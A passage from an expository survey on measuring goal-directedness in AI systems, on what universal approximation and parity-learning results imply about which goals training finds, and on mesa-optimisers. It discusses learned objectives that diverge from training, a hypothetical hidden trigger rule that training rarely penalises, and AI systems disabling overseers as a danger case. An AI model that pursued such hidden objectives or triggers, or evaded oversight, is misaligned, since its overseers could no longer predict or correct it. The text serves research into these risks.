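The penalty is weak if the instructions are short. With one bit of instructions instead of 10, the odds against the listing agent would be only 2 to 1. Orseau and colleagues found a related problem in a version of the test that also penalises devices for computing time but doesn't penalise agents for planning time, so everything might look like an agent. They suggest doubling the length penalty for utility functions, which would reduce the weight of the 58-bit list to 2^−116 but that of the balloon goal only to 2^−4.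 Without any penalty for computing time, the test has the opposite problem, because a device can be a program that contains a goal and plans how to reach it. Calling the system an agent then never saves more than the length of the planning program.

The table shows the grid results. Each number is the negative natural log of the probability that a hypothesis assigned to the triangle's moves, so a lower number means a better fit.

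| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct route to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 940 to 1. This is far less than 70 trillion to 1, partly because a short route uses only a few table entries, so many tables fit it. The random triangle has a 92% probability of being a device, although neither hypothesis predicts it well.

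In another run, the result depended on which agents the observer considered. The triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then changed course and went to the green one. Agents that keep the same goal throughout scored 92.1 and devices scored 64.5 (lower is better), so the triangle looked like a device. When Orseau and colleagues included agents that sometimes switch goals, the agents' score improved to 30.3 and the triangle looked like an agent.

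The test also fixes the planner in advance, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some such assumption is unavoidable. Here the assumption is that an agent's mistakes are random, so Ben, who buys doughnuts he would rather not eat, would count as wanting doughnuts.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the verdict with a score. Their measure needs a model of which variables affect which, a choice of which variables are decisions, the system's policy, and a utility function U. For each level of expected utility that some policy can achieve, they find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. These policies describe what to expect from agents that pursue U with varying competence, without assuming anything else about them. The score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG,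 is

MEG = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(decision | observation) − log(1/n) ) ],

where π′ is one of these policies, n is the number of options at a decision, the sum covers all the decisions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. It measures how much better the best of these policies predicts the system than random guessing would.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves left or right. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and U is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The policy that best predicts the mouse also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, while guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

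The perfect mouse's score of 0.69 means that each move doubles the odds that it is after the cheese rather than moving at random, since e^0.69 is about 2. Ten moves raise the odds by a factor of 1,024, while ten moves by the 80% mouse typically raise them by a factor of only about 7. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because MEG measures how strongly behaviour depends on U, whether the mouse is raising U or lowering it.

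A system always scores zero for a utility it cannot affect, because every policy then has the same expected utility, and the most random policy that achieves it picks actions uniformly at random. A rooster that crows every dawn therefore scores zero for the goal of making the sun rise, no matter how regularly it crows.

A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, which is no better than chance, so it scores zero for cheese even though we can predict it perfectly. But if U can depend on the mouse's own moves, a function that rewards going left gives it the maximum score of 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions if the candidate utility functions are flexible enough. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore be uninformative. Their measure excludes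 U(h, a) only if the person using it doesn't let utility depend on actions, or on anything that records them.

When nobody knows the utility function, the measure is the highest score among a set of candidates. One test used a small grid with a cliff and policies that were optimal for reaching a goal region of one to four squares. With four squares, the optimal policy scored 18.9 for the reward it was optimal for, but 35.4 for the best utility function a neural network could find. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better. If someone blocked those squares, the narrower goal would predict the wrong moves.

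The measure cannot separate means from ends either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect next week only through their effects on tomorrow, the system is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. An observer therefore needn't wait a week for the evidence. But a high score for getting money tomorrow would not show whether the system wants the money itself or something it plans to buy.

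### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A system can fail to reach a goal because it lacks ability, so poor results don't show that it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate ability from effort with the formula

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

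The researchers asked eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to stack simulated blocks. In one task, the model was given three, four or five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure each one any number of times, with an error of about 10% each time. To find out how well a model could measure, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks with the highest estimated heights.

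With five blocks, a random pair has an average total height of 15 cm, and the tallest pair is 17.5 cm. If a model could average 17.3 cm given its measurement errors, but its towers average 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17.3 − 15), or about 0.65. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall on average as its errors allow.

Most models scored below 1, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The most common reason was that they measured the blocks too few times. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but then took only one. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but no better than the others when it also had to choose the arrangement.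 The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score measures something stable. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still far below the level its abilities allowed.

The results cover models from early 2025 and exclude reasoning models, because these often invented the environment's replies. The test also measures only how fully a model pursues the goal stated in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be making too little effort, or it may be pursuing another goal that its developers trained into it, such as giving short answers. A low score is therefore evidence that the model isn't fully pursuing the stated goal, but not that it has no goals.

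### Looking for the map behind the moves

A system can also make bad moves because it represents the positions of things incorrectly. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internals to check for this. They had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on 300 grids, ten times on each, with the whole grid provided as text. On the smallest grids, 7 squares across, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on grids 15 squares across. On the most maze-like grids, only 66.6% of its moves were optimal. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

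The researchers then trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. The network identified about 75% of squares correctly before the model reasoned about its move, but only 60% afterwards. The maps were blurry, but on average they placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the mistakes come from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Chance could account for part of the 57.9%, because two of the four possible moves are often optimal on an open grid. The figure was indeed highest (88.4%) on grids with few walls and lowest (37.4%) in mazes, though the maps also showed walls poorly.

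The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall, with about 87% of moves optimal on it, against 82.5% on the reconstructed maps. The maps did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for any move to count as optimal. The researchers also did not establish that the model uses these maps. Altering its activity changed its moves only when they altered all the layers at once. So far, the internal evidence supports the simple account of the model's behaviour but does not improve on its predictions.

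### The objection that the goal is in the description

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a system fits the formal model someone chose for it.

One of their arguments concerns a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every strategy is equally good at getting cheese there, so wandering is as good as searching. They concede that MEG gives this mouse a score of zero, but point out that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that grid. Zero is the right score, because it means that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal, and no behaviour there could.

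The problem of granularity they raise is harder. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or something to stop its hunger. It may want to eat now, or only to claim the cheese for later. We can add a condition to any description of a goal, and the behaviour so far will usually fit both versions. In MacDermott and colleagues' grid, for example, the nearest squares fitted better as the goal than the region for which the policy was optimal.

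They also consider two mice that smell the same cheese and move at the same time. If the mice are competing, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. Even if one mouse could see the other walk away from the cheese, it would have to decide whether the other was bluffing or had a poor sense of smell. MEG assumes a single agent whose surroundings don't respond strategically. Methods from game theory can handle several agents, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This seriously limits their practical use for AI agents that deal with people and with each other, although a goal could still exist even if calculating it took too much computation.

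Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This shows that the same task can correspond to many different sets of weights, but it is weak evidence about goals, because the networks only sorted points into groups and the classifiers were given raw weights. Gilg and colleagues, by contrast, found their preference vector in a network's activity while it was processing a choice.

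They still accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures where they apply. For safety, they would rather watch agents in realistic simulations without first deciding what the agents want.

### Changing what an action does

The best reply is that only some descriptions still predict a system correctly when its situation changes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds this into its definition of an agent, which is roughly a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe is perfectly placed to stop the water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' test depends only on what a system actually does, and so might classify the rock as an agent.

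In their example, a mouse stands between two squares on ice. It reaches the square it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, against 0.3 if it chooses left. A mouse that chooses right may want the cheese, like the right-hand square, or just have a habit of choosing right. We can distinguish these explanations by changing the situation and giving the mouse time to learn about the change.

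| Situation | Wants the cheese | Likes the right-hand square | Habit of choosing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Right | Right | Right |
| Cheese on the left with 90% probability | Left | Right | Right |
| Mouse slips 75% of the time | Left | Left | Right |

The observer chose these three descriptions, as Rajcic and Søgaard would point out, but does not control which column the mouse's choices will match. If the mouse still turns right after both changes, it is wrong to say it is trying to get the cheese, however we describe the cheese.

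Granularity also becomes less of a problem, because different goals lead to different behaviour in some situations. In an example from *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), a runner training for the Boston marathon who also wants to avoid injury will still go on practice runs, but will lengthen them only gradually. To find out whether a mouse wants cheese or just food, we can offer it bread.

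Arghal and colleagues' study contains a test of this kind. On some grids, the model needed a key to open a locked door on the way to the goal, and it fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it picked up the key in only 17% of runs. The model's behaviour therefore depended on whether it needed the key, as we would expect if it were trying to reach the goal square. But that goal doesn't explain all of its behaviour. Without the door, 75% of the model's wrong moves took it towards the useless key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

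It also matters who or what does the adapting. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, but a thermostat together with its designers is, because the designers would have built it differently for a different heater. Similarly, the definition covers reinforcement learning but generally not the policy it produces, which no longer changes after training. A language model's weights don't change in use either, but the model can respond to changes described in its prompt, as GPT-OSS-20B did with the door. To predict what a finished system will do, we therefore have to change its situation without retraining it.

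Success in such tests doesn't show that anything inside the system corresponds to the goal. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a stricter test of whether the system's internal states change as an agent's beliefs should and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs. This test requires a complete description of how the system works, and McGregor and colleagues note that when such an interpretation exists, it is not the only one.

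The most important limit is that we cannot safely set up the situations we care about most, such as one in which an AI system really could disable its overseers. A goal that has predicted a system's behaviour through many changes is a reasonable basis for forecasting what the system would do in such a situation. But other goals may have made the same predictions in every test and still give a different forecast.

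## Universal approximation and the functions that training misses

Some situations are too dangerous to set up as tests of a finished AI system, so people also try to predict such systems' goals from what neural networks can compute. By the universal approximation theorem, networks can approximate almost any function as closely as we like. If human values can be written as a function, some network approximates it, and another approximates its opposite. The theorem does not establish whether training will find either network. For one simple question about strings of ones and zeros, researchers have written down weights that always give the right answer, but ordinary training fails to find any that do.

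### A function built from small steps

George Cybenko published a version of the theorem in 1989, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published another in the same year. It concerns networks with a single hidden layer, a layer of neurons between the input and the output. The nonlinear function that each hidden neuron applies, called its activation function σ, is continuous and approaches 0 for very negative numbers and 1 for very large ones. The output of the network is a weighted sum of its m neurons:

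f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

For any continuous function g on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance above zero, the universal approximation theorem guarantees that some number of neurons and some setting of the weights keep the network's output f(x) within that tolerance of g(x) at every input in the set. Later proofs extend this result to almost any activation function that isn't a polynomial.

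The lecture notes *Universal Approximation* (Sutherland, 2025) give a short proof for a single input between 0 and 1, using neurons that switch from 0 to 1 at a threshold. Suppose we want to approximate g(x) = x²/2, whose slope never exceeds 1 on this interval, to within 0.1. We put thresholds at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and let each neuron add the amount by which g has risen since the previous threshold. For example, the neuron at 0.3 adds g(0.3) − g(0.2) = 0.045 − 0.020 = 0.025.

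The output is a staircase that follows g. At x = 0.37, the neurons with thresholds up to 0.3 are on, and their contributions add up to g(0.3) = 0.045. The true value, g(0.37), is 0.068. Since g changes by at most 0.1 over a step of width 0.1, the error never exceeds 0.1. Keeping the error within 0.01 would take 100 neurons.

The proof calculates the weights from g, so only someone who already knows g can carry it out. The proof also guarantees nothing outside the chosen set of inputs. At x = 2, the staircase stays at 0.405, its height after the last step, while g equals 2.

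With more inputs, the steps become boxes. Suppose a function has ten inputs between 0 and 1, and changes by at most 0.1 when no input changes by more than 0.1. A grid of boxes 0.1 wide has ten billion boxes, and the network needs neurons for each of them. If we use the value at the centre of each box, the boxes can be twice as wide for the same accuracy, so about ten million are enough, but 20 inputs would still need about 95 trillion. Sutherland notes that any network that can approximate an arbitrary continuous function needs this exponential growth, not just the one in this proof.

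Polynomials, decision trees and lookup tables can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval, just as neural networks can. Karl Weierstrass proved this for polynomials in 1885. Sutherland points out that some network approximates the replies of a very smart human to any text of up to 128,000 bytes, and that an extremely large decision tree can do the same.

In practice, networks need far fewer than ten billion neurons because the functions people care about have structure. *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*, a post on an AI safety forum, gives the example of adding a long list of numbers, which only requires a procedure for adding two numbers, applied repeatedly. According to the post, however, training often misses functions that deep networks could compute very efficiently.

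### Two opposite arguments from the same theorem

The universal approximation theorem can be used to argue for two opposite conclusions about AI. The reassuring argument is that some network computes what people value, so enough data will teach it to an AI system. The alarming one is that some network pursues a harmful goal while behaving well in training, so training may well produce that network. Both arguments assume that training will find certain weights because those weights exist. If existence were enough, it would support both conclusions equally, but a single training run produces only one network.

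The reassuring argument needs further premises, as Leike and colleagues recognised when they proposed training a model of what a user wants. Notebooks' *Expressive Power vs. Learnability* (2024) separates eight claims that lie between the existence of a function and its discovery by training. Universal approximation establishes only that a class of networks contains close approximations to the function. Two further claims are that the right function has the lowest average error in the class, and that the network with the lowest error on a finite sample approaches the right function as the sample grows. Some algorithm also has to find that network, the algorithm has to be practical, and gradient descent has to be such an algorithm. According to Sutherland, finding the weights with the lowest error is NP-hard in general, even for a single neuron of a common type, so no known method does it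 quickly in every case.

Universality even makes it harder to guarantee that a system will learn the right function. Like the gardener's polynomials, a class of networks that can approximate everything can fit any answers to any finite set of questions. Sutherland shows that, as a result, no fixed number of examples can guarantee accurate predictions across all yes-or-no tasks.

### Networks that learned random labels

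In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in standard image datasets with random ones, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled a lorry. They then trained ordinary image-recognition networks on these pictures without changing the training settings. Training still found weights that fitted the random labels perfectly.

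Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. As the share of random labels approached 100%, the error rate on new pictures approached 90%, the error rate of guessing. The same kinds of network did well on new pictures when trained with the true labels.

The architecture could express both solutions, so its expressivity can't explain why only one of them worked on new pictures. The experiment also counts against the idea that training can reach only a small set of simple functions, whatever the weights could express in principle. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, no such set could fit random labels, yet the networks made almost no errors on the randomly labelled training pictures. Regularisation, which adds pressure towards simpler solutions during training, doesn't explain the difference either, because Zhang and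 colleagues found that networks could generalise well without it.

Fitting a list of labels, as in the experiment, is different from learning a rule that works on new cases. Training can miss a rule that takes one sentence to state, so the experiment doesn't show that training can find almost anything a network can express.

### Weights for counting odd and even

The parity of a string of ones and zeros is odd if the string contains an odd number of ones, and even otherwise. The string 10110 contains three ones, so its parity is odd, and changing any one digit makes the parity even. A person can find the parity of a string of any length by reading it in order and remembering only whether the count of ones so far is odd or even.

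The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, processes all the digits at once. In each layer, every position takes weighted averages of information from other positions, an operation called attention, and feeds the result into a small ordinary network. Early theory suggested that transformers might be unable to compute parity. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019), Michael Hahn proved that no transformer can compute parity for strings of every length if each attention step picks out a single position instead of averaging over many.

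Real transformers do average over many positions. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, wrote down weights with which a two-layer transformer of this kind computes parity. It works as follows for a string with k ones:

1. The first layer gives equal attention to every position, so it calculates the share of ones.
2. A small network at each position compares this share with the position's own number, and marks position k.
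3. In the second layer, one part attends more strongly to even positions and another more strongly to odd ones. The difference between their results shows whether the marked position is even or odd.

The transformer classified every test string of up to 1,000 digits correctly, but by tiny margins. If the input fills 1,000 positions and the design's one free constant is set to 1, the transformer gives "odd" a probability of 0.50000038 when the number of 1s is odd and 0.49999962 when it is even. Layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales the numbers in a layer to a fixed spread, can bring these probabilities arbitrarily close to 1 and 0. But when Chiang and Cholak trained transformers in the usual way, the transformers did not learn parity. Other researchers had found the same.

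The hand-written design has some unusual features, such as telling each position how long the whole string is. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that a four-layer transformer can compute parity at every length without such features.

They also proved that no one-layer transformer can do this, however it is trained. But suitable weights do exist for a four-layer transformer, so training must fail there for another reason.

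### Why nearby weights fail

Parity differs from most questions about a string in how many digits can change the answer. A question's sensitivity at a given string is the number of digits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Its average sensitivity is the mean of that number over all strings of the same length.

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to answer several such questions, using 10,000 training strings of 100 digits for each question.

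| Question | Average sensitivity at 100 digits | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Is the number of ones odd? | 100 | Not learned |
| Are there more ones than zeros? | About 8 | Learned perfectly |
| Is the first digit a one? | 1 | Learned perfectly |

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) offers an explanation. Because attention takes averages, changing one digit in 1,000 typically moves an average by only about 0.001. For this change to reverse the answer, later parts of the transformer have to magnify the difference, which also magnifies small errors in the weights.

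Hahn and Rofin turn this into a theorem about transformers that are wide enough for their number of layers. Suppose such a transformer computes parity, answering +1 or −1, and we shift its weights in a random direction. However small the shift, the average squared change in its answers on long enough strings is close to 1 or larger. Replacing the transformer with one that always answers 0 would give a change of 1.

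The weights that compute parity on long strings therefore sit in a very narrow dip in the loss. Gradient descent can easily step over this dip, and the loss outside it has little slope leading towards it. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, the loss around the trained solution became steeper for parity as the strings got longer, but its steepness hardly changed when the task was to decide whether ones outnumber zeros.

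This explains the failure much better than expressivity does, but it doesn't prove that gradient descent must fail. The theorem describes the area around a solution, not the course of training, and it depends on the architecture. Recurrent networks, an older type that reads one digit at a time and updates a memory, learn parity easily and still get it right on strings longer than those in training.

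### Starting from random weights

Kövér and colleagues study the random weights from which training starts. They consider strings with zero sensitivity, meaning that changing any one digit leaves the answer the same. For example, if the question is whether ones outnumber zeros, a string of 70 ones and 30 zeros has zero sensitivity. Parity has no such strings, but the researchers prove that a transformer with random weights has many of them, with probability 1, once the strings are long enough. The weights that compute parity at every length therefore make up exactly 0% of all possible weights.

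This bias is a property of transformers and doesn't just reflect what most functions are like. If we chose the answer for every string by tossing a coin, the resulting function would have only one string of zero sensitivity on average, and about a 37% chance of having none.

Training can reach a solution even when it has zero chance of starting there. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its loss is (w − 3)². A random starting value has no chance of being exactly 3, but training can halve the distance to 3 at each step, moving w from 11 to 7, then 5, then 4, until it is close enough. This works because a weight near 3 is almost as good as 3. But for parity on long strings, Hahn and Rofin's theorem shows that weights near a solution are generally much worse than the solution.

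On its own, the theorem about random weights would rule out too much. It also applies to the question of whether the first digit is a one, because flipping that digit always changes the answer, so no string has zero sensitivity. Kövér and colleagues conclude that this question too is "provably unlearnable" for long enough inputs, but all the transformers they trained on it learned it perfectly at 100 digits.

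The researchers also prove a broader result for the usual form of layer normalisation, which adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. With this form, a transformer can't answer any question about long enough strings with a fixed margin of confidence unless the answer is always the same. They acknowledge that the length at which failure begins may exceed anything used in practice. The training results at 100 digits are therefore better evidence about real systems than the theorems about unlimited length.

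### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

Transformers can learn parity if training also covers the intermediate steps. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied a version in which only some of the digits count and the network has to learn which ones. In their hardest experiment, the answer was the parity of 32 digits in a 64-digit string, and there are about 1.8 billion billion ways to choose those 32.

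A network that has identified 31 of the 32 digits but ignores the last one is correct half the time, no better than guessing, because the missing digit is equally likely to be a one or a zero. The gradient therefore contains almost no information about which digits to use. Kim and Suzuki prove that a method that relies on a limited number of slightly inaccurate gradients does little better than guessing, at least if the errors are the worst possible ones. Other methods succeed. Treating the examples as a system of linear equations gives a quick solution, and researchers have shown that some networks trained by gradient descent can also solve the problem.

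Intermediate steps break the problem into small parts. The 32 digits form 16 pairs, each with its own parity. These 16 results form eight pairs, and so on up to the final answer, for a total of 31 results. Each result depends on just two earlier values. A learner can identify them from the data because the right pair's parity always matches the result, while a wrong pair's parity matches only half the time. Kim and Suzuki prove that a one-layer transformer, applied repeatedly to its own output, can learn every step from a single gradient update if it receives the correct earlier results during training.

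They also ran experiments with 100,000 strings and many small updates. The table shows the results for the hardest case.

| What training scored | Result |
|---|---|
| The final answer only | No better than guessing |
| Every step, based on the model's own earlier steps | The steps improved, but the final answer was no better than guessing |
| The same, with a filter that blocked steps based on uninformative earlier ones | Solved |
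| Every step, with the correct earlier steps supplied | Solved |

The labels for the steps make the task easier partly because they reveal which 32 digits count, and finding those digits is the hardest part. Whoever writes the labels must already know which digits they are.

*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows the same contrast for reinforcement learning on this kind of parity. Lyu, Jia and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer can learn all the steps in a single update if it is rewarded for each step that correctly combines its own earlier results, even when those results are wrong. If only the final answer is rewarded, the gradient hardly depends on which digits count. With 64 digits, its variance across the possible sets of digits is at most M/2⁶⁴, where M limits the size of the gradient and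 2⁶⁴ is about 18 billion billion.

Both studies made the problem easier by designing the transformer to combine two results correctly, so training only had to select which two to combine. Lyu and colleagues also let each step use only the previous step's results. The proofs therefore show how much the training signal can matter, but they don't show that a full-sized language model would learn parity in one update.

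When every digit counts towards the parity, the natural intermediate steps are the running parities. For 10110, with 1 for odd and 0 for even, they are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and each depends only on the previous one and the next digit. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, analyse an idealised learner that finds solutions with small weights in flat regions of the loss. Their upper bound on its error grows linearly with the string's length if it learns the running parities, and exponentially if it learns only the final answer. An upper bound can be far above the true error, so this comparison doesn't prove that learning without steps fails, but their experiments also suggest that it is difficult. They trained transformers on combinations of small parities, and the largest parities they could get the transformers to learn had five digits each.

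Lintilhac and Shaikh also compared the trained transformers with ones whose weights they had written by hand for the same functions. The trained weights were about 100 times smaller overall, and the loss around them was about 100 times flatter. The trained transformers often worked quite differently from the hand-written design and rarely matched it closely. So even when training finds a function that a network has been proved able to compute, the weights in the proof may be a poor guide to how the trained network computes it. The same caution applies to proofs that hand-chosen weights could run an optimiser.

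### What parity can show about goals

Parity is a counterexample to the simplest version of the reassuring argument. Suitable weights exist and correctly labelled examples are unlimited, yet ordinary training fails on long strings. A sound version of the argument would have to show that the available examples distinguish what people value from rival functions, and that the training method can find a function of this kind. The alarming argument has a similar gap, because the existence of a network with a harmful goal doesn't show that training would reach it.

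However, nobody has shown that any particular goal resembles parity. In parity, flipping any digit reverses the answer, whatever the other digits are. Deciding whether to sign a long contract seems different, because changing most of the words would not affect the decision, although changing a few, such as "not", could reverse it. The decision is more like identifying the first digit, which transformers learn well. The comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think human values are unlearnable in the way parity is.

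A tendency towards low sensitivity wouldn't rule out harmful behaviour either. Suppose an assistant behaves well unless 16 specific bits in its input are all ones. This rule has an average sensitivity of only about 0.0005, compared with 16 for the parity of the same bits, because on nearly all inputs changing any one bit doesn't change the behaviour. By this measure, the assistant is almost the same as one that always behaves well. Lyu and colleagues prove that transformers can learn rules of this kind when they receive a reward for each step. If the training inputs were random, all 16 bits would be ones in only about one input in 65,000, so training would rarely reward or penalise the assistant's behaviour in that case.

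A function that a transformer fails to learn under one training setup may be learnable under another. In Kim and Suzuki's experiments, much the same transformer failed when only the final answer was scored and succeeded when the intermediate steps were scored too. Anyone who argues that a harmful goal is too complicated for training to find therefore has to specify the architecture, the data and the training objective. A developer who starts to score a model's reasoning as well as its results could enable it to learn new behaviour, including behaviour nobody wants.

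## Networks that could run an optimiser inside

A network can choose a chess move by using rules of thumb stored in its weights, or by trying out moves internally and comparing the positions they lead to. Training that scores only the moves could produce either kind of network. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) worry about the second kind in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Gradient descent fits this definition because it searches for weights that lower the loss. If the network it finds is also an optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser, there are two objectives, the one the developers chose for training and the one the network uses to choose its outputs.

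The two objectives can lead to the same behaviour throughout training and to different behaviour later, as "go to the coin" and "go right" did in the video game. A network that searches could then pursue its own objective skilfully, even in unfamiliar surroundings.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by what happens inside it. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. They note that a function like Shah's fits even a bottle cap, and they dismiss that function as uninteresting. Their argument therefore needs evidence about the inside of a network, not a representation theorem.

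### Why training might or might not favour search

A network can run an optimiser. By 2019, engineers had designed networks with a built-in planning procedure and had trained others to carry out optimisation algorithms. Hubinger and colleagues also mention evolution, which selected organisms for passing on their genes and produced people who make their own plans, including plans not to have children. These examples show that one optimiser can produce another, but not how often this will happen.

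They give separate reasons for expecting it. One is that search copes well with variety. Suppose training can apply a total of P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. The environment has N kinds of situation, and each needs a different policy. Training can tune a response to each situation, or it can spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure that contributes x bits in every situation. Each situation then gets a total of

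(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. Let P be 1,000, and suppose a 10-bit search procedure costs 500. With 10 kinds of situation, stored responses alone provide 100 bits each, while adding the search procedure leaves only 50 + 10 = 60. With 1,000 kinds, stored responses provide 1 bit each, and adding search raises this to 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, one of which is that the cost of building the search procedure doesn't depend on N.

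Another reason is that a search procedure can be a short description of complicated behaviour. Directions through a long maze have to specify every turn, but a general method for finding paths is fairly short. Training that strongly favours simple networks might therefore find the general method even if it used only one maze.

There are also reasons to expect a network to store responses instead of searching for them. Search uses computation every time the network runs, so a limit on that computation favours working out the answers during training. Gradient descent changes weights in small steps, and a partly built search algorithm may be useless, so weights that implement search may exist without any gradual route to them, as with parity on long strings. Hubinger and colleagues described the conditions that produce mesa-optimisers as very poorly understood. They also assumed that a system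 that searches will have a coherent objective, but admitted that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

### A gradient step inside a transformer

The clearest test of these ideas involves a modest optimiser. Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues wrote down weights with which a single attention layer performs one step of gradient descent on such examples.

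Suppose the prompt gives two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, and asks for y when x = 3. We want to fit the line y = Wx, starting from W = 0. If the loss is half the average squared error, one step of gradient descent changes W by

(η/N) × the sum of (y − Wx) × x over the examples,

where N is the number of examples and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With η = 0.2, the change is 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. The new line is y = x, which predicts 3.

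The attention layer gets the same answer without storing W. The position that holds the question multiplies its own x by the x of each example, which gives 3 and 6. It then weights the examples' y values by these products, which gives 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and multiplies by η/N = 0.1 to get 3. (The original construction has a minus sign here, which a later step removes.) The layer does the same calculation at the position of each example and subtracts the result from that example's y. This leaves 1 and 2, the errors that remain after the gradient step, which a second layer can use for the next step.

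| Steps or layers | W | Remaining errors on the two examples | Prediction for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 |

The predictions approach 6, the correct answer. The construction uses linear attention, which leaves out softmax, the operation that usually makes the attention weights add up to 1.

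### What small transformers learned

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a linear attention layer on a stream of new problems, each with ten examples and ten inputs per example. The trained layer had the same average error as one gradient step with the best learning rate. After a correction for scale, its weights matched the hand-written ones, and averaging the two sets of weights gave a layer that did equally well. On inputs larger than those in training, the layer's predictions got worse in the same way as those of gradient descent.

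This match is much closer than the one Lintilhac and Shaikh found between their hand-written and trained transformers. One reason may be that a single linear layer has few alternatives. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that such a layer can't do better than one gradient step. This kind of proof is more useful for predicting what training will produce than a proof that suitable weights exist, although training could still fail to reach the best solution.

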